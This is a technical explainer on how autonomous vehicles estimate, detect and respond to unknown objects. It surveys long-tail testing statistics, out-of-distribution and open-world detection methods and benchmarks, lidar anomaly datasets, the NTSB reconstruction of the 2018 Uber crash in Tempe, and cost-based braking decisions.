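Even a low rate of dangerous surprises may be hard to reduce. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds that differ in how many kinds of surprise they contain. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. Koopman gives the mileages and the effect of the repairs; the counts of single sightings and the Good-Turing estimates follow from them.

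| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during testing | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Good-Turing share of new kinds among future surprises | close to 0 | 99% |
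| Miles between surprises after repairs | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the world with 100,000 kinds, the developers repair about a thousand faults and the vehicle is hardly safer. They would have to test for about 69 billion miles before repairs halved the rate of surprises. The developers can tell which world they are in from the number of kinds seen only once, but not from the number of surprises during testing. Telling these worlds apart may be the most useful thing a driving team can do with a species estimate.

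Real roads probably lie between these extremes. If half of all surprises came from a few common kinds and half from the long tail, fixing the common ones would raise the interval to 2 million miles, and progress would then nearly stop. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that if the tail is heavy, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make vehicles safe enough, and that vehicles must also detect when they have met a surprise.

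The easiest part of the calculation to dispute is its assumption that each repair covers one kind of surprise. If engineers teach a vehicle to stop for any large object in its lane, one repair covers deer, mattresses and thousands of things nobody has listed. But a repair can also cover only part of one kind. Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses.

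The essay also describes surprises that a count of objects would miss. A person holding a pole with a stop sign could be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed sign or a construction worker about to turn the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes both people and stop signs, but the combination is rare. Good-Turing could count each combination as a separate kind, but this would require a much finer taxonomy and produce far more kinds seen only once.

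### Forecasts for a release decision

To justify release under ISO 21448, developers must estimate how often unknown objects will appear. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires them to explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios and to prove by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. Koopman suggests driving three to ten times the target distance between critical mishaps. The factor of three matches the statistical rule of three, which applies when a test has no mishaps. If the target is one mishap in 100 million miles, ten times that distance is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

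Developers also need to know how many new kinds will turn up after release, since each may require work. Good and George Toulmin extended the Good-Turing idea to this question in 1956. If t is the number of future objects divided by the number in the log, and f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of kinds seen twice and three times, the expected number of new kinds is:

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

Suppose the log has 12 kinds seen once, five seen twice and three seen three times. For another 5,000 objects, t is 0.5 and the forecast is 6 − 1.25 + 0.375, or about five new kinds. The later terms are small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula performs well up to t = 1, when the log has doubled in size, but can become unstable beyond that. For example, at t = 2, a single kind with ten sightings changes the forecast by 1,024.

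That is a severe limit for a fleet. At 20 objects per kilometre, the log of 10,000 objects represents 500 km of driving, and 1,000 vehicles would double that distance after driving half a kilometre each. The rate of objects outside the frozen list should stay near 0.0012 as long as the streets don't change, but the formula can't forecast how many different kinds will appear among them over a year of service. The formula would be better suited to a staged release, in which the fleet would at most double the total distance driven at each stage, and the developers would compare the new kinds they found with the forecast before starting the next. Going from 500 km to a million kilometres would take eleven doublings.

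## Giving a classifier or detector an unknown output

An estimated rate of unknown objects exists only in the designers' calculations, as does the unknown state in a Bayesian network, so a classifier with only known labels still gives one of them to a kangaroo. For the running system to report unknown objects, engineers have to add a test after the classifier or train it differently.

### A threshold on a score

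The simplest change leaves the classifier alone. Engineers take numbers it already computes for an image, such as its raw class scores or its features, and turn them into a single score. If this score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the system outputs "unknown" instead of a label. The highest softmax probability, the entropy and the Mahalanobis distance can all serve as the score. So can the energy, which for two classes is:

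E = −log(exp(z_car) + exp(z_pedestrian))

Energy depends on the raw scores themselves, not only on the difference between them. Scores of 2 and 0.5 give an energy of −2.2, while scores of −3 and −4.5 give 2.8, although softmax gives the car 0.82 in both cases. With a threshold of 0, the system would accept the first image and report the second as unknown.

This helps only if unfamiliar images produce low raw scores, and ordinary training does not ensure that. In the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues where softmax confidence let most unknown images pass, energy and entropy also let most of them pass. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped some networks with unfamiliar textures but gave no clear advantage on two other collections of unknown images.

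False alarms are the other weakness. If 5% of known objects fail the test, a vehicle that passes 20 known objects per kilometre reports a false unknown about once per kilometre. On the imagined road where a new kind of object appears every 42 km, there would be about 42 false reports for each new kind, even if the score catches every new kind. Averaging the score over successive video frames could remove some false reports, but not those for a known object that looks odd in every frame.

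### An extra class for everything else

Engineers can also train the classifier with an extra class called "other". They collect images of outliers to stand in for unknown objects, label them "other" and train the network as usual. The network then computes a score for "other", which is compared with the scores for the known classes. It can also learn features that separate known objects from outliers, which training on known classes alone does not require.

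The weakness of this approach is the choice of stand-ins for unknown objects. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboard and porcupine, with images of cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. When they tested it on the remaining classes, it put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the outlier class, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the class names with a language model, which is a rough method. The word "mouse" probably lies near "keyboard" because it also names a computer device, but the pictures show the animal.

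They conclude that the outliers in training must be representative of those the system will encounter, and mention driving as a case where each unknown object may be different. An extra class still suits objects that a team has seen but does not want to name separately, such as the 35 kinds outside the taxonomy in the log of 10,000 objects. But a network trained on the mattresses and deer in that log may recognise the next mattress as "other" and still label a kangaroo "pedestrian".

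Outlier exposure uses the same stand-ins without adding a class. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = error on known images + α × error on outliers, measured against equal probabilities for all known classes

The weight α sets how much the outliers count. At run time, the system reports an unknown object when its confidence is low.

Li, Lu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the photographs used as outliers. A more serious problem was that accuracy on altered images of the known classes, such as images with noise, dropped by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. A vehicle needs to recognise a car in fog, so a method that lowers the network's confidence on unusual images in general may do more harm than good.

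Larger networks with broader training are a more promising but slow remedy. The same researchers compared twelve networks of different sizes and training histories. Larger networks learned more features that separated known from unknown images, but improvement was very slow on similar-looking classes. Even the best of six scores stayed below the oracle, which had also been trained on unknown images. The researchers still recommend extensive training on many classes. Such training also changes what "unknown" means, since a network trained on internet-scale data has probably been trained on images of kangaroos, even if its labels don't include them.

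Modelling how common each input is seems a more direct solution, but it can also fail. Li, Lu and colleagues described the features of ImageNet photographs with one bell-shaped distribution per class. When they replaced the measured spread of the features with a cruder one, the model fitted the known images less well but detected unknown ones better.

### A boundary around each class

Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced OpenMax in 2015, an early method that draws a boundary around each known class and needs no stand-in outliers. For each class, it averages the raw scores of correctly classified training images, then fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances from this average. The distribution gives the probability that a new image lies too far out to belong to the class. OpenMax moves a corresponding share of the class's score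 to a new "unknown" score.

Suppose an image has raw scores of 1 for car and 4 for pedestrian, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.95 for pedestrian. If there is a 0.75 probability that the image lies too far from the average pedestrian, three of the pedestrian's four points move to "unknown". If we leave the car's score unchanged for simplicity, the scores become 1 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 3 for "unknown", and softmax now gives "unknown" a probability of 0.79.

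The method rejects objects that are far from every known class. It may therefore fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, or accept a kangaroo as one because its scores are similar to a pedestrian's. Methods based on the Mahalanobis distance apply much the same idea to features.

### When detection is impossible

No boundary can separate objects that produce identical measurements. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when known and unknown objects never produce the same measurement. In their setting, an algorithm chooses which measurements to accept using only examples of known objects, and is then tested on a mixture of known and unknown objects. Detection is learnable if some algorithm can, with high probability, bring its error as close as desired to the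 lowest possible value in every situation the assumptions allow.

They distinguish two strengths of this guarantee. Under uniform learnability, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will suffice for every permitted situation. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good answer, but the number of examples it needs depends on the situation and has no general limit.

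| What engineers may assume | Learnable at all? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown objects do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap of more than a fixed width separates them | yes | yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of known or of unknown objects changes smoothly | yes | yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex (no dents or holes) | not with two or more measurements | no |
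| As above, and known objects have a density, so they do not pile up on points or lines | yes | no, even if the known region has a limited size |

The first row is negative because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing known objects from unknown ones. A new measurement between two known ones belongs to a known object under some of these divisions and to an unknown object under others. The result also disproves a conjecture from earlier theoretical work.

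When a gap between known and unknown objects is guaranteed, the algorithm can draw a ball around each known example, with a radius equal to the gap, and accept everything inside. No unknown object can lie that close to a known one, so the algorithm never accepts one. At first it also rejects many known objects, but the balls fill the known region as examples accumulate. If that region has a limited size, a finite number of balls covers it, so the number of examples needed can be calculated in advance.

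That number can be too large to be useful in practice. If covering the region takes ten balls along each dimension, two measurements require 100 balls, but 256 features require 10^256. Engineers also cannot check the gap using known objects alone, because it depends on objects that nobody has collected. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. The dogs that overlapped with cats show that a network's features do not always have these properties.

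### Objects that a detector learns to ignore

A detector can also miss an unknown object entirely. Ordinary training encourages this because it usually treats every unannotated region as background. If a mattress in a training image has no annotation, the detector learns to ignore it. *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) attributes many missed objects to the lack of labels for unknown ones.

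Other unknown objects do get a box, but with a known label. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, followed 15,704 unknown objects through a detector that had learned 20 classes. The objects came from the other 60 classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detector placed a candidate box on 67.3% of them and gave every candidate the label of a known class. For example, it labelled 66% of trucks "car".

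Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) found in *Beyond Known Objects*, using a different detector, that the confidence scores for unknown objects largely overlapped with those for background, so a threshold that removes the background also removes many unknown objects. On the test set with the 15,704 objects, seven published open-world detectors each still gave unknown objects a known label between about 3,100 and 11,300 times.

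### Detecting "some object"

Because of this overlap with background, several newer methods first estimate whether a box contains any object. They use the features of each candidate box to compute a score that doesn't depend on the class. If this score is high and no known class has high confidence, the system reports an unknown object.

*Beyond Known Objects* adds such a score to an existing detector without retraining it. Part of the score is the negative-aware norm, which divides the sum of the features' absolute values by the number of positive features. The features (4, −2, −1, 0) have a norm of 7/1 = 7, while (2, 2, 2, 1) have 7/4 = 1.75. Concentrated activity, as in the first example, was more common for objects than for background. But the norm was also high for small fragments and for boxes at the edge of the image, so the score combines it with the box's confidence, size and position.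 A small classifier learned this combination in minutes from about 400 images.

The combined score separated unknown objects from background more than four times as widely as confidence did (0.538 against 0.126, measured as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's). The 400 images included annotated unknown objects, so the choice of stand-ins still matters. It probably matters less than it does for an extra class, because the method needs to learn only what objects have in common. The method could still classify a patch of spilled gravel as background because it has no clear outline.

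NEST gave its detector a single "not known" output for everything outside the 20 known classes, including background. This removed almost all the false known labels, but the detector then found only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It could output only 100 boxes per image, and most of them were background. The typical background box had a "not known" probability of 0.84, against 0.69 for an unknown object, presumably because unknown objects can resemble known ones, as a zebra resembles a horse, more than background such as sky does.

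Reversing the order to put boxes with a lower "not known" probability first raised the share found to 37.6%. The researchers then trained a ranker to predict how well each box fits an object, measured by intersection over union (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). A well-fitting box looks similar for known and unknown objects, so the ranker can learn from known classes alone. It raised the share to 43.5% and lowered accuracy on the known classes by less than one point.

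### Open-world detection since 2021

NEST belongs to research on open-world object detection, which Joseph and colleagues began in 2021 with a detector named ORE. Such a detector must label known objects, report others as unknown and learn the new classes once people have annotated them. The usual benchmark, M-OWODB, introduces 80 classes in four stages of 20, and at each stage objects from the classes not yet introduced serve as the unknowns.

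During training, ORE and many of its successors pick unannotated regions that look like objects and pseudo-label them "unknown". According to Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, these regions are often parts of known objects or plain background, which blurs what the detector learns. Majee and colleagues choose the regions more carefully. Their method discards boxes with low object scores, sets aside as background those that differ most from known objects, and selects up to ten per image that differ from both known objects and background. They report that its unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown", is nearly 2.4 times that of leading earlier methods.

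DEUS, a detector by Heo and colleagues, gives unknown objects their own region of the feature space. It fixes 128 directions with equal angles between them, half for known objects and half for unknown ones. For each box, an energy formula turns its agreement with each half into a score. For example, with two directions per half, agreements of 2 and 1 with the known half give a score of log(e² + e¹) = 2.31, and agreements of 0 and −1 with the unknown half give 0.31. Subtracting the known score from the unknown score gives an offset of −2. Training pushes this offset below a negative margin for known objects and above a positive margin for pseudo-labelled unknown ones. With a margin of 1, an offset of −2 incurs no penalty for a known object but a penalty of (1 + 2)² = 9 for an unknown one.

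At run time, DEUS takes a score that rises with the evidence for any known class, which is a rough sign that some object is present, and adds a rescaled offset to it. Adding the two raised recall of unknown objects in the first stage from 36.8% to 65.1%, while accuracy on known classes stayed about the same. On aerial and satellite images, DEUS found 58.1% of unknown objects in the first stage but only 28.1% in the second.

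The table gives first-stage results on M-OWODB. Accuracy on known classes is given as mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and adds fewer false or mislabelled boxes. The last row is *CODE* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a model already trained on pairs of images and text.

| Detector | Year | Approach to unknown objects | Unknown recall | Known-class mAP |
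|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 2021 | pseudo-labels and energy | 4.9% | 56.0 |
| OW-DETR | 2022 | pseudo-labels from the network's attention | 7.5% | 59.2 |
| PROB | 2023 | probability of "some object" | 19.4% | 59.5 |
| OrthogonalDet | 2024 | separate features for "object" and class | 24.6% | 61.3 |
| O1O | 2024 | odd one out among groups of known classes | 49.3% | 65.1 |
| NEST | 2026 | ranking by how well boxes fit | 43.5% | 62.4 |
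| DEUS | 2026 | separate regions for known and unknown | 65.1% | 66.2 |
| CODE | 2026 | image-text model with described attributes | 86.0% | 70.0 |

### What the recall figures leave out

Detectors have improved since 2021, but they can't be ranked as precisely as the table suggests. Predicting a box that overlaps no annotated object does not lower unknown recall, so in the extreme case described by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, a detector could find almost everything by covering the image with a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown". They exclude DEUS and the detector of Majee and colleagues from their comparison because both keep a variable number of boxes per image. The public code for Majee and colleagues' detector allows up to 10,000, while NEST and most others keep 100.

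The same problem affects NEST's figures to a lesser degree. On a version of the benchmark with the classes in random order, NEST found 42.5% of unknown objects and OrthogonalDet found 14.4%. When the researchers limited NEST to the same number of "unknown" boxes as OrthogonalDet, about 12 per image, its recall was 20.7%. That was still higher than OrthogonalDet's, but most of the original difference came from NEST reporting more boxes. For a vehicle that reacts to each report, the 20.7% figure may be more useful.

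Annotation errors also affect the results. After correcting duplicate annotations in M-OWODB, Heo and colleagues reran two older detectors. PROB's recall rose from the published 19.4% to 28.3%, and OrthogonalDet's from 24.6% to 36.3%. The O1O and DEUS results probably also use the corrected annotations, whereas NEST's comparison uses the older published figures.

Precision would expose excess reports, but measuring it requires complete annotations. If a box labelled "unknown" covers a traffic cone that nobody annotated, the test counts a correct report as an error. *Beyond Known Objects* addresses this with COCO-Open, which increases the number of annotated unknown objects in a set of 890 images from 433 to 1,853.

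*FindMeIfYouCan* points out that benchmarks that borrow AUROC from image classification miss unknown objects the detector has not boxed, because AUROC compares only the scores of the boxes the detector outputs. Some of the supposedly unknown test images in these benchmarks also contained known classes.

Even in a well-annotated test, the network may have already seen "unknown" objects in training. Most open-world detectors start from a network trained on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and microwave ovens. Those objects are unknown only in that the detector has no annotated boxes for them. Xu and colleagues give a similar warning about their 86.0%, because the earlier training of image-text models may have included the benchmark's classes. They prefer a test on five specialised collections, including underwater, medical and surgical images, where CODE reaches an average precision of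 21.7 for unknown objects and 40.8 for known ones.

### Unknown animals and unknown debris

A detector can give more information than "unknown" if its classes form a tree. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) proposes labels such as "unknown animal" and "unknown debris", since a vehicle might wait for a deer but drive around debris. The paper's detector, BOUND, learns broad categories along with the specific classes within them. It multiplies the score of a specific class by a power of its parent category's score, so a low score for "animal" also lowers the score for "dog". When no specific class fits, BOUND gives the broader category as the label, as in one image where it labelled an excavator "land vehicle".

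The broad label was often wrong. On one benchmark, BOUND assigned at most 29.9% of the unknown objects it found to the correct parent category. On another, where all classes of a category arrive in the same stage, the figure was about 5%, because a detector that has learned only animals, people and vehicles has no basis for the category "food". With about 1,200 classes divided at random into known and unknown, accuracy was 79.5% with a three-level tree and 38.1% with a five-level tree. A designer who wants reliable broad labels should therefore keep the tree shallow and include several known members in every category.

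Zhang, Gao and colleagues' system gives each category a region in feature space and learns how much room to leave for members it has not seen. During training, they hide a known class such as giraffe and teach the system to place giraffes in an "animal" region built from the remaining animals. In the last stage that included unknown objects, the system chose the correct category for 49.5% of those it found, against 45.4% for the best of four older methods. Because the detector missed many objects, the system found and correctly categorised only 26.7% of all unknown objects.

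Such a figure can easily mislead. At an earlier stage, the accuracy was 65.0%, but the correct answer for about half of the unknown objects was just "object", because the detector had not yet learned enough related classes. In older benchmarks, "object" is the correct answer for at least 90% of unknown objects.

### Detectors prompted with text

Open-vocabulary detectors take a list of object names as text and look for those objects, including classes for which they have no annotated boxes. If electric scooters appear on the streets, an engineer can add "electric scooter" to the list without retraining. This greatly reduces the number of classes the system lacks, which raises the question of whether it still needs an unknown output.

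A detector given a list of class names still chooses from that list, so it can mislabel an object that isn't on it. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tests this by giving the detector only the names of classes absent from the image, so any confident detection is an error.

*The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving detectors only eight of COCO's 80 class names instead of all 80, with accuracy measured on the same eight classes. One version of Grounding DINO, a widely used text-prompted detector, lost 16.2 points of average precision with the shorter list. For every 100 objects whose names were missing, it reported 52 as one of the eight classes. In one image, it labelled a vase as a bowl. Detectors that process the image independently of the text lost little accuracy.

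The researchers' remedy is to give the detector more names. Another model suggests eight names from a list of 1,203, based on what it recognises in the image. Names closely related to the requested classes are removed, and the detector uses the rest as context but may report only the requested classes. Even without that filtering, the suggested names reduced the false reports from 52 to 10 per 100 for one detector and from 58 to 24 for another. The detector then no longer labels the vase a bowl, but it doesn't report it as unknown either, so a vehicle using this method would miss an object instead of mislabelling it.

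A detector can also produce an unknown output by matching objects against a list of extra names. *UNCOVER* (2024) uses a language model to list further objects that a vehicle might encounter, adds them to the detector's prompt, and reports any match as an unknown object. The list includes overlapping names such as "animal" and "dog" because the detector responds differently to each. The paper acknowledges that no such list can be complete.

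The five specialised collections give evidence on both sides. Xu and colleagues list results for a text-prompted detector with different sources of names for the unknown objects. The figures are average precision:

| Names for unknown objects | Underwater | Medical | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet classes | 19.6 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| suggested by a language model | 24.7 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
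| the true names | 34.8 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| CODE, without names | 24.7 | 13.7 | 21.7 |

Names suggested by a language model did nearly as well on average as the true ones, which supports the case for text prompts. But even the true names were almost useless for medical images. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) suggests that such failures happen because some objects look too similar to tell apart in words, and rare objects have too few captioned images. The comparison with CODE isn't quite fair, because CODE also learns from labelled images of the known classes in each collection.

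CODE describes classes by attributes such as shape and texture, and largely preserves a box's unknown score when the box resembles several known classes about equally. It multiplies this score by one minus the product of the highest known-class probability and its lead over the second. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the factor is 1 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.975, so the unknown score barely changes. This makes CODE less likely to mislabel unknown objects that share features with several known classes, but it also favours "unknown" for a woman pushing a bicycle, who belongs to a known class. Xu and colleagues report weaker results on video-game images, where the classes look very similar, and suspect that the system confuses some unknown objects with similar known classes.

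### Obstacles in lidar scans

Most of these results come from everyday photographs, and evidence from 3D road scenes is more recent. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first public dataset of road anomalies with dense labels for lidar points. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserts synthetic objects into real scans, which takes less work than collecting real anomalies but cannot fully reproduce how real materials reflect a laser.

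In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 scans, with real obstacles such as cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts in some of the scenes. Some scans were recorded at night, in rain or in snow. A point counts as unknown if it belongs to an object that is outside the 19 known classes and stands on or directly beside the drivable surface. The label is therefore limited to obstacles, and an unlisted object such as a bin on the far side of the pavement doesn't count.

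The benchmark uses the simplest kind of unknown output. A model gives each point a known class and an anomaly score, and points that score above a threshold are labelled "outlier". Yan and colleagues report substantial gaps between models' performance at labelling known classes, at ranking unknown points by anomaly score, and at doing both together.

A good ranking can still give a poor output, as a rough calculation shows. Each test scan contains about 308 unknown points. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, and the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The model then flags about 293 unknown points and 997 known ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged points are actually unknown. The intersection over union for the outlier class is 293 / (308 + 997), or 22%.

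Yan and colleagues choose the threshold on separate recordings that also contain annotated unknown objects. Those recordings have about 86 unknown points per scan, less than a third as many as the test scans. A threshold that balances false alarms against missed points on those recordings may therefore be too strict for the test scans. A team preparing a vehicle for the road has the harder task of choosing a threshold without knowing how many unknown objects the vehicle will meet or what they will look like.

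## What the rest of the system should do with an unknown object

Labelling an object as unknown makes a vehicle safer only if it changes how the vehicle drives. After detection, tracking links the detections of one object over time, motion prediction estimates where the object will go, and planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed. All three stages normally rely on the class label, so engineers have to give them something else to use when the class is unknown.

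### What the class label normally supplies

| Information | Usual source | Replacement for an unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Size | typical dimensions of the class, even if part of the object is hidden | measured outline, with a margin for hidden parts |
| Speed | typical and top speed of the class | measured speed, with a generous limit on acceleration |
| Likely path | lanes for cars, pavements and crossings for pedestrians | present motion, plus the area the object could reach by turning or speeding up |
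| Harm if struck | injury to a person, damage to a car | the worst harm plausible for an object of that size and motion |

Of all the parts of the system, tracking depends least on an object's class. If a detector finds a box 20 metres ahead and a tenth of a second later finds one of the same size 15 centimetres to the side, both boxes almost certainly belong to one object, whatever their labels. The tracker should therefore keep an object's history when its label changes.

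The system can predict an object's motion less precisely when it doesn't know the object's class. Suppose an unknown object is crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second. If its speed and direction stay the same, it will move 3 metres in two seconds. If the designers allow for an acceleration of 3 m/s² in any direction, it could be up to ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 metres from that predicted position. After four seconds the margin is 24 metres, which covers the whole road. A planner can't avoid such a large area, so beyond the first second or two it has to give more weight to likely positions than to merely possible ones.

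Without a class label, the harm a collision would cause is the hardest thing to estimate, because a cardboard box and a crouching child can have the same outline. The planner has to allow for a child until other evidence rules one out.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did. Its classes were vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, plus "other" for unknown objects. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

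| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
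| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Two design choices explain most of the wrong path predictions. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so they counted as obstacles only if they were already in the car's path. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. Between the first detection and 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman walked from the left-turn lanes into the next lane, which was clear evidence that she was crossing, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it relabelled her.

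The crash involved a misclassified pedestrian, though people sometimes cite it as an example of an unknown object. The taxonomy included pedestrians, but the software never assigned that label, and a badly designed catch-all class made the error worse. Sensors can measure an object's movement even when its type is unknown, so the designers were wrong to conclude that its direction of travel must be unknown too.

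A correct label would have helped only if the software had kept it. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by only 5 m/s² each second. Stopping from 44 mph (71 km/h) within those limits takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within those limits.

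The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Instead it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

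The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming video on her phone. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when that can only reduce the impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed, because the new version also labelled the pedestrian correctly.

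### When braking beats continuing

Uber's pause was an attempt to deal with a real problem, since many reports of unknown objects are false. Suppose a vehicle receives a report of an unknown object in its lane, and p is the probability that the object is a solid obstacle. Otherwise it is something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or nothing at all. The costs are in arbitrary units:

| Action | Solid obstacle | Harmless object or false alarm |
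|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 5 | 1 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 |

Braking for a real obstacle costs 5 because the vehicle sometimes hits it anyway at lower speed. Needless braking costs 1 for the delay, the discomfort and the risk that someone runs into the back of the vehicle. The expected costs are:

brake: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

continue: 100p

Braking has the lower expected loss when 100p exceeds 1 + 4p, that is, when p is above 1/96, or about 1%. With these losses, a vehicle should brake even if 19 reports out of 20 are false.

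With enough false alarms the answer changes. Suppose a vehicle meets ten solid unknown obstacles in its lane over 1,000 km, and its detector reports nine of them. The table gives the total cost of each policy for different numbers of false reports over the same distance, leaving out the missed obstacle, which costs the same either way:

| False reports | Probability of a solid obstacle | Brake for every report | Ignore every report |
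|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.1% | 135 | 900 |
| 855 | 1.0% | 900 | 900 |
| 1,800 | 0.5% | 1,845 | 900 |

Braking for an obstacle that isn't there is called phantom braking. In the first row it happens about once every 11 km, which passengers would hate, but braking is still by far the better policy. In the last row, ignoring the detector is the better policy, so the vehicle hits all ten obstacles. Reducing false alarms therefore improves safety as well as comfort, because it makes real reports worth acting on.

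The answer also depends on the traffic and on what the obstacle might be. If a lorry is following closely, the figure for braking might be 9 higher in both columns. The threshold then rises to 10/96, or 10.4%, and the vehicle should no longer brake for a report that is right 9.1% of the time. If the obstacle could be a person, both figures in the obstacle column might be a hundred times as high. The threshold then falls to about 0.01%, and braking is still the better choice even with 1,800 false reports, or about one every 550 metres. Nobody would put up with a vehicle that braked that often, so engineers would have to find a way to rule out a person in most of these cases.

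Slowing down gently is often better than either extreme. If its loss is 30 for a solid obstacle and 0.2 for a harmless one, it has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.28% and 3.1%. It also gives the system more time to determine whether the object is solid. Uber's one-second pause gave its system more time too, but the car travelled about 20 metres at 44 mph without braking.

A planner that knows when its perception is unreliable can also become less cautious in general. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained software drivers by trial and error in CARLA, a driving simulator, to follow slower cars along 150 metres of straight road without hitting them. The researchers sometimes removed some of the other cars from the driver's view.

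A driver trained with perfect perception always crashed when the car directly ahead was invisible. A second, trained with cars missing from its view but without warning of them, drove defensively all the time. A third, which was told which cars might be missing, braked less than the second in every test and kept a shorter distance when its view was correct. These results support giving the planner a measure of uncertainty instead of a fixed safety margin, but only in principle, because the driver that received warnings finished just a third of its runs under mixed conditions, the warnings were always accurate, and the hidden objects were ordinary cars.

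### Redundancy that needs no class

The system can guard against a wrong or missing label by also keeping an occupancy map, which doesn't use labels and so registers a mattress the same way as a car. The map divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates the probability that each one is occupied. A laser pulse that returns from a cell raises the probability, and one that passes through lowers it. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and each return multiplies them by 4, three returns give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%.

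The system can also compare successive maps to estimate how an occupied region is moving. In Tempe, this could have shown something crossing the road while the label kept changing. But an occupancy map cannot distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box, and spray or exhaust can also fill cells, so using the map causes additional phantom braking. Repeated returns from the same cloud of spray aren't independent evidence, so multiplying the odds each time makes the estimated probability of occupancy far too high. The system also needs a rule for combining the map's and detector's outputs when they conflict.

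Shared training data can defeat this safeguard. Many newer systems use a neural network to predict occupancy from camera images. If that network learns from the same recordings as the detector, both may learn to ignore a mattress that the labellers marked as empty road. Their errors would then be correlated, like those of the redundant image classifiers that Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tested. An occupancy map calculated directly from lidar distances avoids this weakness because it doesn't learn from labels.

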